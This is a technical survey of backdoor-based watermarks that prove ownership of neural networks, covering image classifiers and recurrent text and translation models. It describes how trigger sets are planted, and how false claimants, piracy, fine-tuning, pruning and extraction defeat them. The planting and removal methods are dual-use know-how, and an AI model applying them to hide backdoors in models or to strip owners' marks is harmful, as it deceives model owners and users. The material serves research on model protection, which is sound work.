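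Deriving labels from a hash of the input helps only if every change to the input changes the hash. Liu and colleagues also defeated DAWN, a scheme that returns wrong answers to a small share of customers' queries. DAWN derives those answers from a keyed hash of each input, and the hash ignores tiny changes so that a customer cannot detect the mark by sending nearly identical pictures. More than 88% of the adversarial examples were close enough to the originals to keep the same hash, and a false claimant could discard the rest.

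The level 2 scheme of Kallas and Furon has no such tolerance. If a claimant prepared transferable pictures in advance, the final alteration would redraw all the labels. By the same reasoning as before, the claimant would need about 2ᴿ attempts, so level 2 should also stop false claims with early dates. Liu and colleagues did not test it.

### A second trigger set in the same model

Someone who has copied the model file can also plant their own trigger set in it. The model then returns each party's labels for that party's triggers, so both can show a genuine watermark. Researchers call this ownership piracy.

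Adi and colleagues tested the effect of adding a second trigger set on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They took models that had been watermarked while being trained from scratch, trained them on 100 new trigger images for as many epochs as the original set had received, and then fine-tuned them. The recovery rate rose slightly for the original labels and fell sharply for the new ones. This is probably because a copier can only mark a finished model, and marks added at that stage are easier to remove. If the result held generally, a verifier could settle a dispute by fine-tuning the model and seeing which mark lasts.

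Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) at the University of Chicago got the opposite result in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*. They rebuilt the 2018 method for handwritten digits, faces, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Their copier had 5,000 of the original training pictures and trained for ten epochs, or one for the faces.

| Task | Accuracy before and after | Owner's labels before and after | Copier's labels after |
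|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.5%, 97.4% | 100.0%, 48.8% | 93.0% |
| Faces | 98.4%, 95.4% | 99.8%, 53.3% | 98.0% |
| Traffic signs | 96.0%, 95.7% | 100.0%, 98.0% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7%, 84.0% | 100.0%, 98.2% | 98.0% |

They then repeated the 2018 procedure, with equal training for both trigger sets and ten epochs of fine-tuning. On digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the copier's recovery rate averaged 82% and the owner's 57%. Their networks were much smaller than the ResNet-18 used in 2018, which may explain the difference, but neither group tested this by varying the network. Until someone does, a verifier shouldn't use fine-tuning to decide which mark is older.

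The dates of the commitments are a better guide to ownership. A recovery rate of 57% is still far above chance, so the owner can prove that their mark is in the model, and an owner who published the commitment before releasing the model has the earlier date. The owner can also produce the original model file, which contains only their own mark.

Li and colleagues instead try to make it impossible to add a second mark. They replace the list of secret pictures with a small pattern, usually a block of 6 × 6 pixels set to extreme values of 2,000 and −2,000, where normal pixels lie between 0 and 1. The owner trains the model from scratch to satisfy two rules. When the pattern is stamped on a picture, the model must still return the correct class, which the researchers call null embedding. When the pattern's values are reversed, the model must always return one planted label. The first rule makes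 the model's normal classification depend on the pattern, so a copier who trains in a different pattern disrupts what the model has learned.

The pattern also identifies its owner. The owner uses a private key to sign a text containing a name and a date, and hashes of this signature determine the pattern, its position and the planted label. A verifier can check the signature and derive the pattern from it again. The signature does not prove that the date is correct, because an owner could sign any date.

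In tests on six tasks, including speech and motion data, training a marked model for ten epochs to add a copier's own pattern (one epoch for the face task) cut its accuracy to between 11% and 36%. The copier's pattern worked on 5% to 28% of inputs, below the 80% that the verifier required. On handwritten digits, adding a second pattern took ten times as much training as building a marked model from scratch. This protection lowers the accuracy of the owner's model by two points on CIFAR-10, from 87.6% to 85.6%, and by at most 1.3 points on the other tasks.

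This protects an owner who forgot to publish a commitment, but disclosure is still a problem because someone who learns the pattern can train the model to ignore it. Li and colleagues therefore suggest planting several patterns and revealing one at a time.

### Triggers in a hash chain

*ChainMarks* combines protection against forgery with gradual disclosure. The owner picks a secret seed K and applies a one-way function F again and again. With L triggers,

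B_L = F(K), and Bᵢ₋₁ = F(Bᵢ) for the others.

Each trigger is one result in a chain computed from a seed, and it looks like random noise. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, written as a number in base C, where C is the number of classes, so that each digit names a class. To test a claim, the verifier rebuilds the chain from the seed and compares the model's outputs on the triggers with the digits.

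A false claimant can still alter noise pictures until a model returns the right digits, but the altered pictures no longer form a chain. To get pictures that do, the claimant can only try one seed after another. This should also defeat transferable adversarial examples, because making them requires altering pictures in the same way.

The chain lets the owner reveal the triggers in stages. Someone who knows B₂₀ can compute B₁₉ down to B₁, but not B₂₁, so the owner can show 20 triggers in a first dispute and keep the rest for later. The owner still uses up triggers, which the zero-knowledge method avoids, but the chain needs only hashing and black-box access.

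After training, the models returned all the planted labels. Accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.1% to 68.3% on CIFAR-100. Of the five schemes compared, including the 2018 method, only *ChainMarks* resisted the forged trigger sets. The comparison seems to leave out the dated commitments that are part of the 2018 method, so it mainly shows how well a list of independent pictures resists forgery without them.

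The acceptance threshold in *ChainMarks* is too low. On CIFAR-10, it accepts 14 matches out of 100 and puts the chance of an accidental pass below one in ten million, but this calculation assumes that each class occurs exactly ten times among the labels. A network may put nearly all noise in one class, and the number of accidental matches is then roughly the number of labels equal to that class. With random digits as labels, this number is 14 or more about 12% of the time, so a false claimant would need to try only about eight seeds or signatures to succeed. The verifier should require 29 matches to reduce the chance to one in ten million. *ChainMarks* also suggests accepting 14 matches out of the first 20 triggers, which is sound because the probability of an accidental pass is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

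A hash chain cannot produce photographs, so an owner who wants relabelled training images has to use something like level 2. Namba and Sakuma showed that noise is also easy for an operator to filter out.

### A signature check beside the network

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, adapt a 2022 construction by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. They place a separate circuit next to the classifier, without changing the network's weights. The circuit contains the owner's public key. If a query includes a valid signature for the picture, the circuit replaces the classifier's answer with the planted label. All other queries get the ordinary answer.

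Their trigger set consisted of 100 handwritten digits, each labeled using a keyed hash of the picture. With valid signatures, the recovery rate was 100% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Without them, it was 14% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, consistent with chance. Accuracy did not change because the classifier was the same.

The keyed labels also help to trace leaks. The researchers simulated 100 customers, each with a copy of the model that had its own labels for the same pictures. Every copy returned all of its own labels and, on CIFAR-10, an average of 10.04% of another customer's. The highest overlap was 23%, about what one would expect by chance for the highest of 9,900 pairings.

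Ngo and colleagues prove that the mark survives any change to the classifier, but they assume that the circuit stays in place. A copier who has the file, as in the company's case, can delete the circuit and keep the network. The researchers acknowledge that the mark also does not protect against model extraction. It is therefore better suited to a model that users cannot take apart than to one that the owner hands over.

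Because the circuit is separate from the rest of the model, it is as easy to add as to remove. Someone with a copy of another person's model could attach a circuit containing their own public key and produce valid signatures for it. A verifier would therefore still need a dated record of which key came first.

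## How the mark is lost: retraining, compression and imitation

A dated trigger set helps the company only while the suspect model still returns the set's labels. The operator of the web service might train the copied model further, delete some of its weights, or use its outputs to train a new network. Any of these can lower the recovery rate, even if the operator doesn't know about the mark.

### The four fine-tuning tests of 2018

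Adi and colleagues tested four kinds of fine-tuning, which combine two choices. The copier trains either the whole network or only its output layer, which turns the network's internal description of a picture into one score per class. Before training, the copier either keeps the existing output layer or resets it to random numbers.

The attacker in these tests was well equipped, with as many training images and epochs as the owner. But the learning rate was 0.001, the final rate from the original training and a hundredth of the initial one, so each update changed the weights only slightly.

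Models trained with the mark from scratch kept roughly their full recovery rate in all four tests, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Models marked after training did no better in any test and sometimes much worse, especially on CIFAR-100 when the copier randomised the output layer and retrained the whole network. Test accuracy was nearly the same for both kinds of model. The paper does not explain the difference. One likely reason is that a mark added at the end is a small change to weights that already worked without it, so further training on ordinary pictures can undo it without reducing accuracy on those pictures.

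In the test that replaced only the output layer, the new layer learned from ordinary pictures alone, yet the model still returned the planted labels. The mark must therefore sit partly in the earlier layers, which produce much the same features for an abstract image labelled "automobile" as for pictures of automobiles.

### A new task and the old output layer

Someone who copies a model may also want to use it for a different task. Adi and colleagues retrained their marked models on other data sets, including STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes.

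| Marked model trained on | Then retrained on | Test accuracy on the new data | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 81.87% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 77.3% | 62% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.53% | 24% |

All three rates are far above chance. When the researchers fine-tuned the ImageNet model on ImageNet again, it kept all 100 labels.

But the company could not obtain the figures in the table through the web page. A model retrained for a new task has a new output layer, often with different classes, which may not include "automobile". Adi and colleagues therefore saved the original output layer and put it back for the test. A verifier would need the operator's model file to do the same.

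A dishonest claimant could also exploit this procedure. The output layer of ResNet-18 takes 512 numbers per picture, which is usually enough to fit a new output layer to somebody else's network that gives 100 pictures any labels the claimant chooses. The verifier should therefore accept only an output layer that the owner committed to, along with the trigger set, before the dispute.

### Why imitation can lose the mark completely

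A copier who imitates a model through extraction usually sends it only ordinary inputs. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, use a tiny network to show what then happens to the mark. The network receives two numbers between 0 and 1, x₁ and x₂, and should answer 1 if their sum is above 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner also wants it to answer 1 whenever x₂ is −1, a value that no customer sends. If R(z) is the larger of z and 0, the marked network answers 1 when

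R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1 > 0.

For ordinary inputs, the left side equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, as the task requires. For x₂ = −1 it equals x₁, which is positive, so the network gives the planted answer. A second network, trained on the first one's answers to ordinary inputs, arrived at

0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1 > 0.

The two networks give the same output on nearly all ordinary inputs. But for x₂ = −1, the new left side is at most −0.04, so the copy outputs 0 and the mark is lost, even though the copier did not try to remove it.

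In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured this loss on real classifiers. Their copier used the marked model to label 25,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, none of which the owner had used, and trained a copy on them. The copy returned 20% of the labels planted on abstract images. Training it took 158 minutes, compared with 112 for the marked model, and lowered accuracy by at most 3.7 points across the three kinds of mark tested. On MNIST, the copy returned 8.6% of the planted labels and lost 0.3 points of accuracy.

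The researchers call this full removal, which is accurate for MNIST but slightly overstated for CIFAR-10, where chance alone would give about 10%. An owner would still have grounds for suspicion but little basis for a lawsuit.

A copier who also has the model file can save time. In the same study, the copier first trained the marked model with a strong penalty on large weights, which damaged the mark and lowered the accuracy. The copier then fine-tuned the damaged model on the original marked model's answers. This took 33 minutes to reach the accuracy of the first attack. After 190 minutes, accuracy was 0.9 points below the original marked model's.

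Imitation also violates an assumption of the 2018 security theorem, which is that any method able to remove the mark could make even a useless model accurate in the same time. Imitation cannot do this, because copying a useless model produces a useless copy. One could repair the assumption by requiring only that some method can train an accurate model that fast, given free correct labels. But real copiers have to pay for correct labels, and avoiding that expense is a large part of why they copy.

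### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues try to make the mark inseparable from the task. They found that an ordinary marked network uses partly different units for triggers and for normal inputs, so someone copying the network can reproduce its performance on the task without the mark. Their method trains the network to represent both kinds of input in the same way.

The owner stamps a small pattern on pictures of one class and labels them all as another, the target class. A measure called the soft nearest neighbour loss then tracks how well the triggers mix with genuine pictures of the target class inside the network. For N pictures with internal representations xᵢ, it is

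S = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ),

where j runs over the other pictures in the same group as i (triggers or genuine pictures), k runs over all other pictures, and T sets how much distant pictures count. If the groups lie far apart, the fraction is close to 1 and S is close to 0. If two groups of equal size mix completely, the fraction is about one half and S is about 0.69. On batches that contain triggers, the owner subtracts κ times the sum of S over the layers from the usual loss, so that training pushes the groups together. A larger κ makes the mark harder to lose but costs more accuracy.

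The researchers tested this against a copier who knew the network's design but not the stamped pattern, had all the owner's training inputs without their labels, and trained a copy from scratch on the marked model's answers. The table compares the method with ordinary training on the same kind of trigger. The recovery rates are for the extracted copies, minus the rate for an unmarked model.

| Task | Accuracy of the marked model, ordinary and entangled | Recovery after extraction, ordinary and entangled |
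|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.03%, 98.91% | 0.31%, 65.68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.48%, 90.31% | 8.96%, 58.10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 91.64%, 88.33% | 5.68%, 24.63% |
| Spoken words | 98.11%, 97.50% | 3.55%, 41.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.82%, 85.41% | 7.83%, 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.11%, 53.85% | 8.31%, 21.55% |

The method lowers accuracy by 0.81 points on average, but the ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST lost more than three. The method works best on the easier tasks. On CIFAR-10, the marked model had a recovery rate of only 25.74% before anyone copied it, so there was little to preserve. Jia and colleagues say that an owner can claim any of these copies with 95% confidence in fewer than 100 queries, but by that standard one honest operator in 20 would face a false accusation.

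The triggers also share one pattern and one target class. Randomly labelled pictures have no common target class, so an owner can't entangle them in quite the same way.

### Retraining against relabelled pictures

Relabelled training images are more vulnerable to retraining than abstract images. Suppose the marked model classifies a relabelled ship as "frog" with probability 0.99. If a copier retrains the model on this picture with its true label, the picture adds at least 4.6 to the loss, compared with 0.01 for a ship classified correctly with the same confidence. Retraining therefore corrects the triggers most strongly, even if the copier does not know which pictures they are. An abstract image appears in no public data set, so retraining can change its label only indirectly.

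*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) has the best comparison of the two kinds of trigger. The copier had the model file, half of the test set (5,000 pictures for CIFAR-10), and pictures from another data set, which the marked model had labelled. The table gives the recovery rates for the abstract images of the 2018 method and for the relabelled training images of Namba and Sakuma. All the marked models started at 100%.

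| Change to the model | Trigger set | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for ten epochs | Abstract | 51% | 51% | 60% |
| | Relabelled | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| Imitation | Abstract | 41% | 35% | 24% |
| | Relabelled | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Pruning | Abstract | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| | Relabelled | 92% | 100% | 100% |

After fine-tuning, about half of the abstract trigger images still received their assigned labels, but almost none of the relabelled images did. Accuracy fell by less than five points in both cases. A rate of 1% on CIFAR-10 is about the chance level for wrong labels, so no usable mark remains.

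The comparison is imperfect because the relabelled models also used exponential weighting. That technique is meant to protect the mark, so it probably does not explain the loss. More importantly, the copier's data did not overlap with the owner's training set. Fine-tuning on other photographs of ships and dogs was enough to make the models assign the relabelled pictures to their true classes again. Retraining on the trigger pictures themselves should do at least as much damage, but Lee and colleagues did not test it. Keeping those pictures private, as the company has done, therefore does not protect the mark from fine-tuning.

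Hu and colleagues found a similar loss without exponential weighting. They marked a model with 250 rotated CIFAR-10 pictures that had random labels, and the model returned those labels 92.27% of the time. Fine-tuning reduced this rate to 16.13% and lowered accuracy only from 91.55% to 90.85%. Distillation reduced the rate to 13.07%, but the copy's accuracy was 85.32%. By the binomial formula, an unrelated model would reach 16.13% about once in 500 tries and 13.07% about once in 16.

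By contrast, when Kallas and Furon fine-tuned gently, few of the relabelled pictures lost their assigned labels. These studies used different learning rates, numbers of epochs and data, so a claim that a watermark "survives fine-tuning" means little without the settings.

### How the 2021 studies defined removal

Lee and colleagues tested 11 trigger-set methods on five data sets against six known attacks and three new ones in which the copier knows how the owner makes triggers. They conclude that every method is vulnerable to at least five of these attacks and that none is ready for real use.

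This verdict depends partly on their threshold. They count a mark as removed if the recovery rate falls below 80% and accuracy falls by no more than five points. By this rule, the abstract images failed on CIFAR-10 even though 60 of 100 labels survived, which is overwhelming evidence against coincidence. Even the 24 labels that survived imitation are well above chance.

Random labels have an advantage against the new attacks. The copier trains an autoencoder to produce imitation triggers, then trains the model to give them other labels. On CIFAR-10, when the triggers were handwritten digits that all shared one label, this left a recovery rate of 17.26%, compared with 99.10% after ordinary fine-tuning. For abstract images with different labels, the rate fell only from 60% to 54%. This makes sense, because the copier can't infer the label of a secret abstract picture from a new one.

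Lee and colleagues recommend drawing the triggers from the training distribution and giving them all the same label. Drawing them from that distribution protects against an operator who filters queries, but their own table shows that relabelled pictures were far easier to lose. Using a single label makes the mark last longer under ordinary fine-tuning, but the owner can no longer calculate the probability of chance matches exactly and is vulnerable to a copier who knows the method.

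Their pruning test was mild, although its results look reassuring for both kinds of trigger. It removed weights only from the fully connected layers, and the only such layer in the ResNet-56 used for CIFAR-10 is the output layer. The MPAI test deleted half of a network's weights and did far more damage.

In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) used a stricter definition of removal. They tested 11 schemes, including some that mark the weights, and based each scheme's threshold on how often unmarked models matched its labels. For the 2018 method, the threshold was 15.04% on CIFAR-10 and 0.66% on ImageNet. With 100 triggers, an attack succeeded only if it left at most 15 matches on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. The copy also had to stay within five percentage points of the marked model's accuracy.

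The 2018 mark also failed by this definition. Imitation from scratch removed it on both data sets, whether the copy used the same network design or a different one. Imitation that started from a network already trained on other pictures also removed it on both, as did the weight-penalty attack of Shafieinejad and colleagues. Lukas and colleagues call imitation from an already trained network transfer learning, but it differs from the transfer that Adi and colleagues tested because it discards the marked weights.

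The copier had a third of the training data for changing an existing model, and could use all of it, but without the true labels, for imitation. Imitation from scratch needed at least 20,000 pictures on CIFAR-10, while starting from a trained network needed about 5,000. On ImageNet, both needed at least 500,000. Training an ImageNet model from scratch took about 100 hours on one graphics card, or $43 at the cloud prices of the time. Starting from a trained network took 23 hours and cost about $10. These computing costs would not deter anyone who thinks the model is worth stealing, but having to collect the half a million suitable pictures needed for ImageNet might.

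Across all 11 schemes, the best attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and by at most three points on ImageNet. On ImageNet, removing entangled watermarks lowered accuracy the most. These watermarks survived imitation by a network of the same design, the attack Jia and colleagues built them to resist, but not imitation by a network first trained on other pictures. Lukas and colleagues suspect that the mark sits in the early layers, which such a network largely keeps from its earlier training.

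One attack failed because the copier had no pictures from the task and used unrelated photographs instead. The copy of the CIFAR-10 model kept almost every mark, including the abstract images, and the ImageNet copy was too inaccurate to be useful. Copying with unrelated photographs apparently transfers some of what the model learned about unusual inputs. This may also explain why Lee and colleagues, whose copier mixed in pictures from another data set, recovered more labels after imitation than one would expect.

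### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, analyse pruning as a game. The owner knows the trigger, while the copier sees only the marked model and has to guess which units carry the mark. If the copier prunes a share k of the units, the model assumes that the recovery rate W falls to at most

W₀ exp(−ak) + e, with a = γη/ρ.

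Here W₀ is the initial rate, e is a remainder that the copier cannot remove, and η is the effectiveness of the pruning. The owner chooses γ, the share of triggers in training, and ρ, the share of units that carry the mark. Pruning also lowers accuracy by αk and costs the copier ck in effort. If β is the value to the copier of destroying the mark, the best amount of pruning is

k* = (1/a) ln(βW₀a/(α + c)),

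provided that βW₀a is larger than α + c. Otherwise, the copier does best not to prune at all.

Under the formula, a larger ρ slows the mark's decay, so owners would benefit from spreading the mark over many units. But according to the paper's abstract, sparse watermarking resists removal, which seems to contradict this. The formula also implies that a mark decays faster if the owner trains on more triggers, and the paper does not explain why. Because the formula gives only an upper limit on the recovery rate, it cannot guarantee that any of the mark survives. The experiments, run on CIFAR-10, used a stamped square with one fixed label, so they do not test random labels. The copier in these experiments pruned between 0.5% and 5% of the units.

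Hu and colleagues give a more general reason for the fragility of abstract triggers. They prove that if triggers and normal inputs never overlap, some internal representation keeps everything useful for the task and nothing about the planted labels. The theorem does not establish how easily a copier will find that representation, so they tested this by giving copiers 20% of the original training data and attacking 20 marked models for each method. They set each acceptance threshold so that at most one of 20 unmarked models would pass. The table shows the share of attacked CIFAR-10 models that the owner could still identify.

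| Method | Accuracy before the attack | After fine-tuning | After distillation | After pruning and fine-tuning | After adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 method | 94.1% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| Entangled watermarks | 91.5% | 60% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Class-feature watermark (2026) | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 55% | 90% |
| TOPMark | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 2018 mark was much easier to remove in Hu and colleagues' tests than in the original ones. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned with a procedure from earlier work on removing watermarks, whereas Adi and colleagues used the lowest learning rate from the model's original training. The 2026 class-feature watermark survives imitation well but does worse when the copier prunes the model and then fine-tunes it.

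Hu and colleagues' own method, TOPMark, does not change the model's top answer for a trigger and hides one bit in the probabilities of the other classes. A hash of the owner's name, the model's name and a secret key divides these classes into two groups. The verifier averages the probabilities in each group and reads the bit from which average is larger. Because the top answers stay the same, the mark hardly interferes with the task, and accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points on six data sets.

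Some of the perfect scores are weak evidence that the mark survives in usable copies. On CIFAR-100, adversarial pruning left the mark readable in every model but reduced accuracy from 75.6% to 14.9%, too low for the copies to be useful. When a copier imitated the CIFAR-100 model using only its top answers, the owner could identify only 55% of the copies, though their accuracy had also fallen to 52.5%.

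The method works well only if the suspect service shows at least about three probabilities. The company's case does not meet this condition because the web page shows a single word, and an operator who fears detection can always limit the output to that.

An owner limited to single answers can still use more triggers, as *DeepTracer* does. Suppose the owner used 2,000 randomly relabelled pictures, and the model still matched 13% of the labels after distillation, the rate Hu and colleagues measured. An unconnected ten-class model would match as many less than once in 100,000 tries. But using so many relabelled pictures would probably reduce accuracy considerably more than the 250 did.

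## Recurrent networks: shuffled labels for pixel sequences, questions and translations

The image classifiers described so far take in a whole picture at once. A recurrent network takes in its input one piece at a time, such as one word of a sentence, and updates a running record of what has come before. This record is a list of numbers, the hidden state. If xₜ is the piece at step t, the simplest kind of recurrent network computes the new hidden state as

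hₜ = φ(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b),

where φ is a fixed function and the weights W, U and b are the same at every step. After the last piece, an output layer turns the final hidden state into a score for each class. A recurrent network can also produce a sequence, for example a translation, one word at a time. Two widely used designs, the LSTM and the GRU, add gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep.

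A trigger set consists only of inputs and outputs, so an owner can plant one in a recurrent network with few changes. Tan and colleagues did this for handwritten digits, questions and translations. As in the 2018 method, they add a few triggers to each batch of ordinary examples and compute the loss on all of them together.

### Digits read pixel by pixel

Sequential MNIST uses MNIST's handwritten digits, but the network receives each image as a sequence of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and classifies it after the last one. The shuffled-label trigger set needs no changes, so a particular "3" might get the label "8".

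This is harder for the network than for an image classifier, because after the last pixel it must still distinguish this "3" from all the others using a hidden state of only 100 values. The marked LSTM still recovered 100% of the labels, with a test accuracy of 98.17%, compared with 98.38% for an unmarked one. The marked GRU recovered 99.80% of the labels, with a test accuracy of 97.97%, compared with 98.36% for an unmarked one.

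### A question with the wrong category

TREC-6 is a collection of questions, each labelled with the kind of answer it calls for. The six categories are abbreviations (ABBR), entities such as animals or instruments (ENTY), descriptions (DESC), people (HUM), locations (LOC) and numbers, including dates (NUM). TensorFlow's catalogue of data sets lists about 5,500 training questions and 500 test questions, averaging ten words each.

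Tan and colleagues give three examples of their triggers:

| Question | True category | Planted category |
|---|---|---|
| When was Ozzy Osbourne born? | NUM | DESC |
| What is ethology? | DESC | NUM |
| Who produces Spumante? | HUM | LOC |

In the first question, a network that has learned the task will rely heavily on the word "When", which usually signals a date. If it gives NUM a probability of 0.97 and DESC only 0.01, the trigger adds −ln 0.01 = 4.6 to the loss. Training could reduce this by weakening the link between "When" and NUM, but the network would then misclassify many ordinary questions, and the loss on those in the same batch counteracts the change. Tying the exception to the rest of the sentence, especially the rare name, lowers the trigger's loss while raising the loss on ordinary questions less.

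A customer who asks when Ozzy Osbourne released his first album might therefore also get the label DESC. Tan and colleagues did not test how far the planted errors spread to similar questions. On the other hand, a service that classifies questions has no obvious reason to suspect this one.

### Sentences with other sentences' translations

For translation from English to French, the researchers used two recurrent networks joined together. The first reads the English sentence, and the second writes the French one word by word, taking into account the words it has already written. For an English sentence x and a French sentence y₁, …, yₘ, the usual loss is

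L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x).

The planted "label" is now a whole sentence, and every word of it contributes to the loss.

Tan and colleagues made the triggers in two ways. In the first, they took real sentence pairs and shuffled the French sides, so that "Who are our builders?" was paired with "Nous avons une grâce du Pape" ("We have a grace from the Pope"). In the second, they combined random words from each language's vocabulary, pairing "Basket, popularity epidemics to" with "Desquels le constatons habillement", for example. The two methods worked about equally well.

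The shuffled pairs had to come from a different domain than the training data. If the model learned to translate from parliamentary speeches, for example, the triggers could come from news commentary. The paper's only explanation is that this prevents overfitting to a specific domain. A likely reason is that pairs from the same domain would contradict too much of what the model has to learn. Parliamentary speeches repeat the same phrases thousands of times, and a shuffled pair would give such a phrase a wrong translation. News sentences share less wording with the speeches, so the model can learn them as exceptions more easily. Although these triggers are ordinary sentences, they are therefore closer to the abstract images used in the 2018 method than to relabelled training images.

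### The trigger set and the Gatekeeper key

The paper's main proposal is the Gatekeeper, a secret key in the form of a second input sequence; the trigger set is secondary. The network processes the key alongside the real input, using its existing weights, and uses the key to compute an extra set of gate values that multiply the hidden state. Most of these values are close to 1 with the genuine key, and the information passes through, but many are lower with a counterfeit key, and the network performs worse. The scheme also writes a text signature into the signs of hidden values computed from the key.

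In the version that Tan and colleagues tested, customers use the model without a key. Training therefore adds up the loss with the key, the loss without it and a penalty for the signature. A verifier needs the model itself to check the key, but the owner can check the trigger set just by sending in the triggers. The recovery rate without the key is therefore the one that matters for an owner with black-box access.

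The researchers did not train a model with the trigger set alone, so the best way to estimate how much the trigger set reduces performance is to compare the models that carry only the key with those that carry both. All figures in the table are for use without the key. Translation quality is in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the output's wording matches a reference translation.

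| Task | Network | Unmarked | Key only | Key and trigger set | Result on the triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential MNIST | LSTM | 98.38% | 98.36% | 98.17% | 100% |
| | GRU | 98.36% | 98.30% | 97.97% | 99.80% |
| TREC-6 | Two-way LSTM | 87.88% | 86.71% | 86.16% | 100% |
| | Two-way GRU | 88.48% | 87.46% | 86.05% | 100% |
| English–French | GRU | BLEU 29.33 | BLEU 29.60 | BLEU 29.11 | BLEU 100 |

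The two-way networks read each question forwards and backwards. A BLEU score of 100 means the translation model reproduced the planted sentences essentially word for word.

By this comparison, the trigger set lowered accuracy by 0.19 and 0.33 percentage points on the digits and by 0.55 and 1.41 points on the questions, and it lowered the translation score by 0.49 BLEU. The apparently larger drops on TREC-6 amount to about three and seven questions, because its test set has only 500. With the genuine key in use, the same comparison gives drops of 0.71 and 0.85 points. The figures are averages over five runs, given without the spread between runs. A somewhat larger drop on TREC-6 would make sense, because a hundred triggers would be nearly 2% of its training questions but less than 0.2% of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures.

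The trigger set also adds little training time. The unmarked translation model trained for 51 hours, the model with the key for 102, and the model with both the key and the trigger set for 116, so most of the increase comes from the key.

### After fine-tuning and overwriting

Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned the marked models on new data, without the key or the triggers. In a separate test, they overwrote the key by training a new one into the model. The table gives the results on the original triggers.

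| Task | Network | Before | After fine-tuning | After overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential MNIST | LSTM | 99.8% | 99.6% | 52% |
| | GRU | 99.8% | 99.4% | 78% |
| TREC-6 | Two-way LSTM | 99.81% | 98.77% | 98.08% |
| | Two-way GRU | 100% | 99.23% | 98.08% |
| English–French | GRU | BLEU 100 | BLEU 100 | BLEU 100 |

These results are less useful to a remote owner than they appear, because the researchers measured all of them with the genuine key in place. Someone who queries a web service cannot insert a key into its model, and the paper does not report how many labels the altered models return without the key. The difference could be large, since a counterfeit key reduced recovery on TREC-6 from 100% to 64.58% in the GRU and from 99.81% to 44.79% in the LSTM.

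The fine-tuning results also differ sharply from those of Lee and colleagues, where only 6% of the planted labels on relabelled MNIST pictures survived. Tan and colleagues do not report the learning rate or length of their fine-tuning, so gentler fine-tuning may explain the difference.

Overwriting did the most damage on the digits, although the new key was not aimed at the triggers. But with ten classes, matching 52% of the triggers is still good evidence. Even if the set had only 25 triggers, an unrelated model would match 13 or more about once in six million tries.

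Pruning damaged the models more. On the digits, the recovery rate was about 70% to 80% after 40% of the weights were deleted. The same amount of pruning reduced the translation model's BLEU score to 0, which would make the model useless to a copier.

### A p-value made for synonyms

Tan and colleagues measure the strength of the evidence with a test from *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2021). That paper's method marks a text service's answers by replacing certain words with synonyms. A secret hash picks one of M + 1 interchangeable words. Because this choice is random, an unconnected model should match it with a probability of about 1/(M + 1), and the number of matches follows a binomial distribution.

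Tan and colleagues replace 1/(M + 1) with 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and report p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for every model with a trigger set. They do not state how many triggers they used, but for TREC-6 with 100% recovery, the formula gives a p-value that low only with 14 or more triggers.

For shuffled labels, 1/C is a good approximation only if the classes are about equally common, which is true of MNIST's ten digits but not of TREC-6's categories. Spark NLP's *TREC(6) Question Classifier* (2021) lists 391 ENTY, 366 HUM, 343 DESC, 274 NUM, 233 LOC and only 26 ABBR in a sample of 1,633 questions.

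With these proportions, shuffling the labels of 100 questions leaves about 20 unchanged. An accurate unmarked model will match most of those and a few others by mistake, so it can expect about 20 matches, compared with 16.7 at a rate of 1/6. The difference matters for borderline results. By the binomial formula, 30 or more matches would occur once in 1,500 tries, but an accurate unmarked model would reach 30 about once in 90. A permutation test avoids this error, though the correction makes no practical difference for the paper's 100% recovery rates.

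The paper does not define C for translation, where it has no obvious meaning. For the random-word triggers, a verifier can bound the probability of a chance match without it. The translation model has a vocabulary of 15,000 words, so if the owner draws each of a sentence's four French words independently and uniformly, an unconnected model produces exactly that sentence with a probability of at most 15,000⁻⁴, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Returning one such sentence is as strong evidence as returning 21 randomly drawn question labels. For the shuffled translations, the verifier could run a permutation test with BLEU as the score, which needs no value for C.

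### Film reviews and e-mails with two classes

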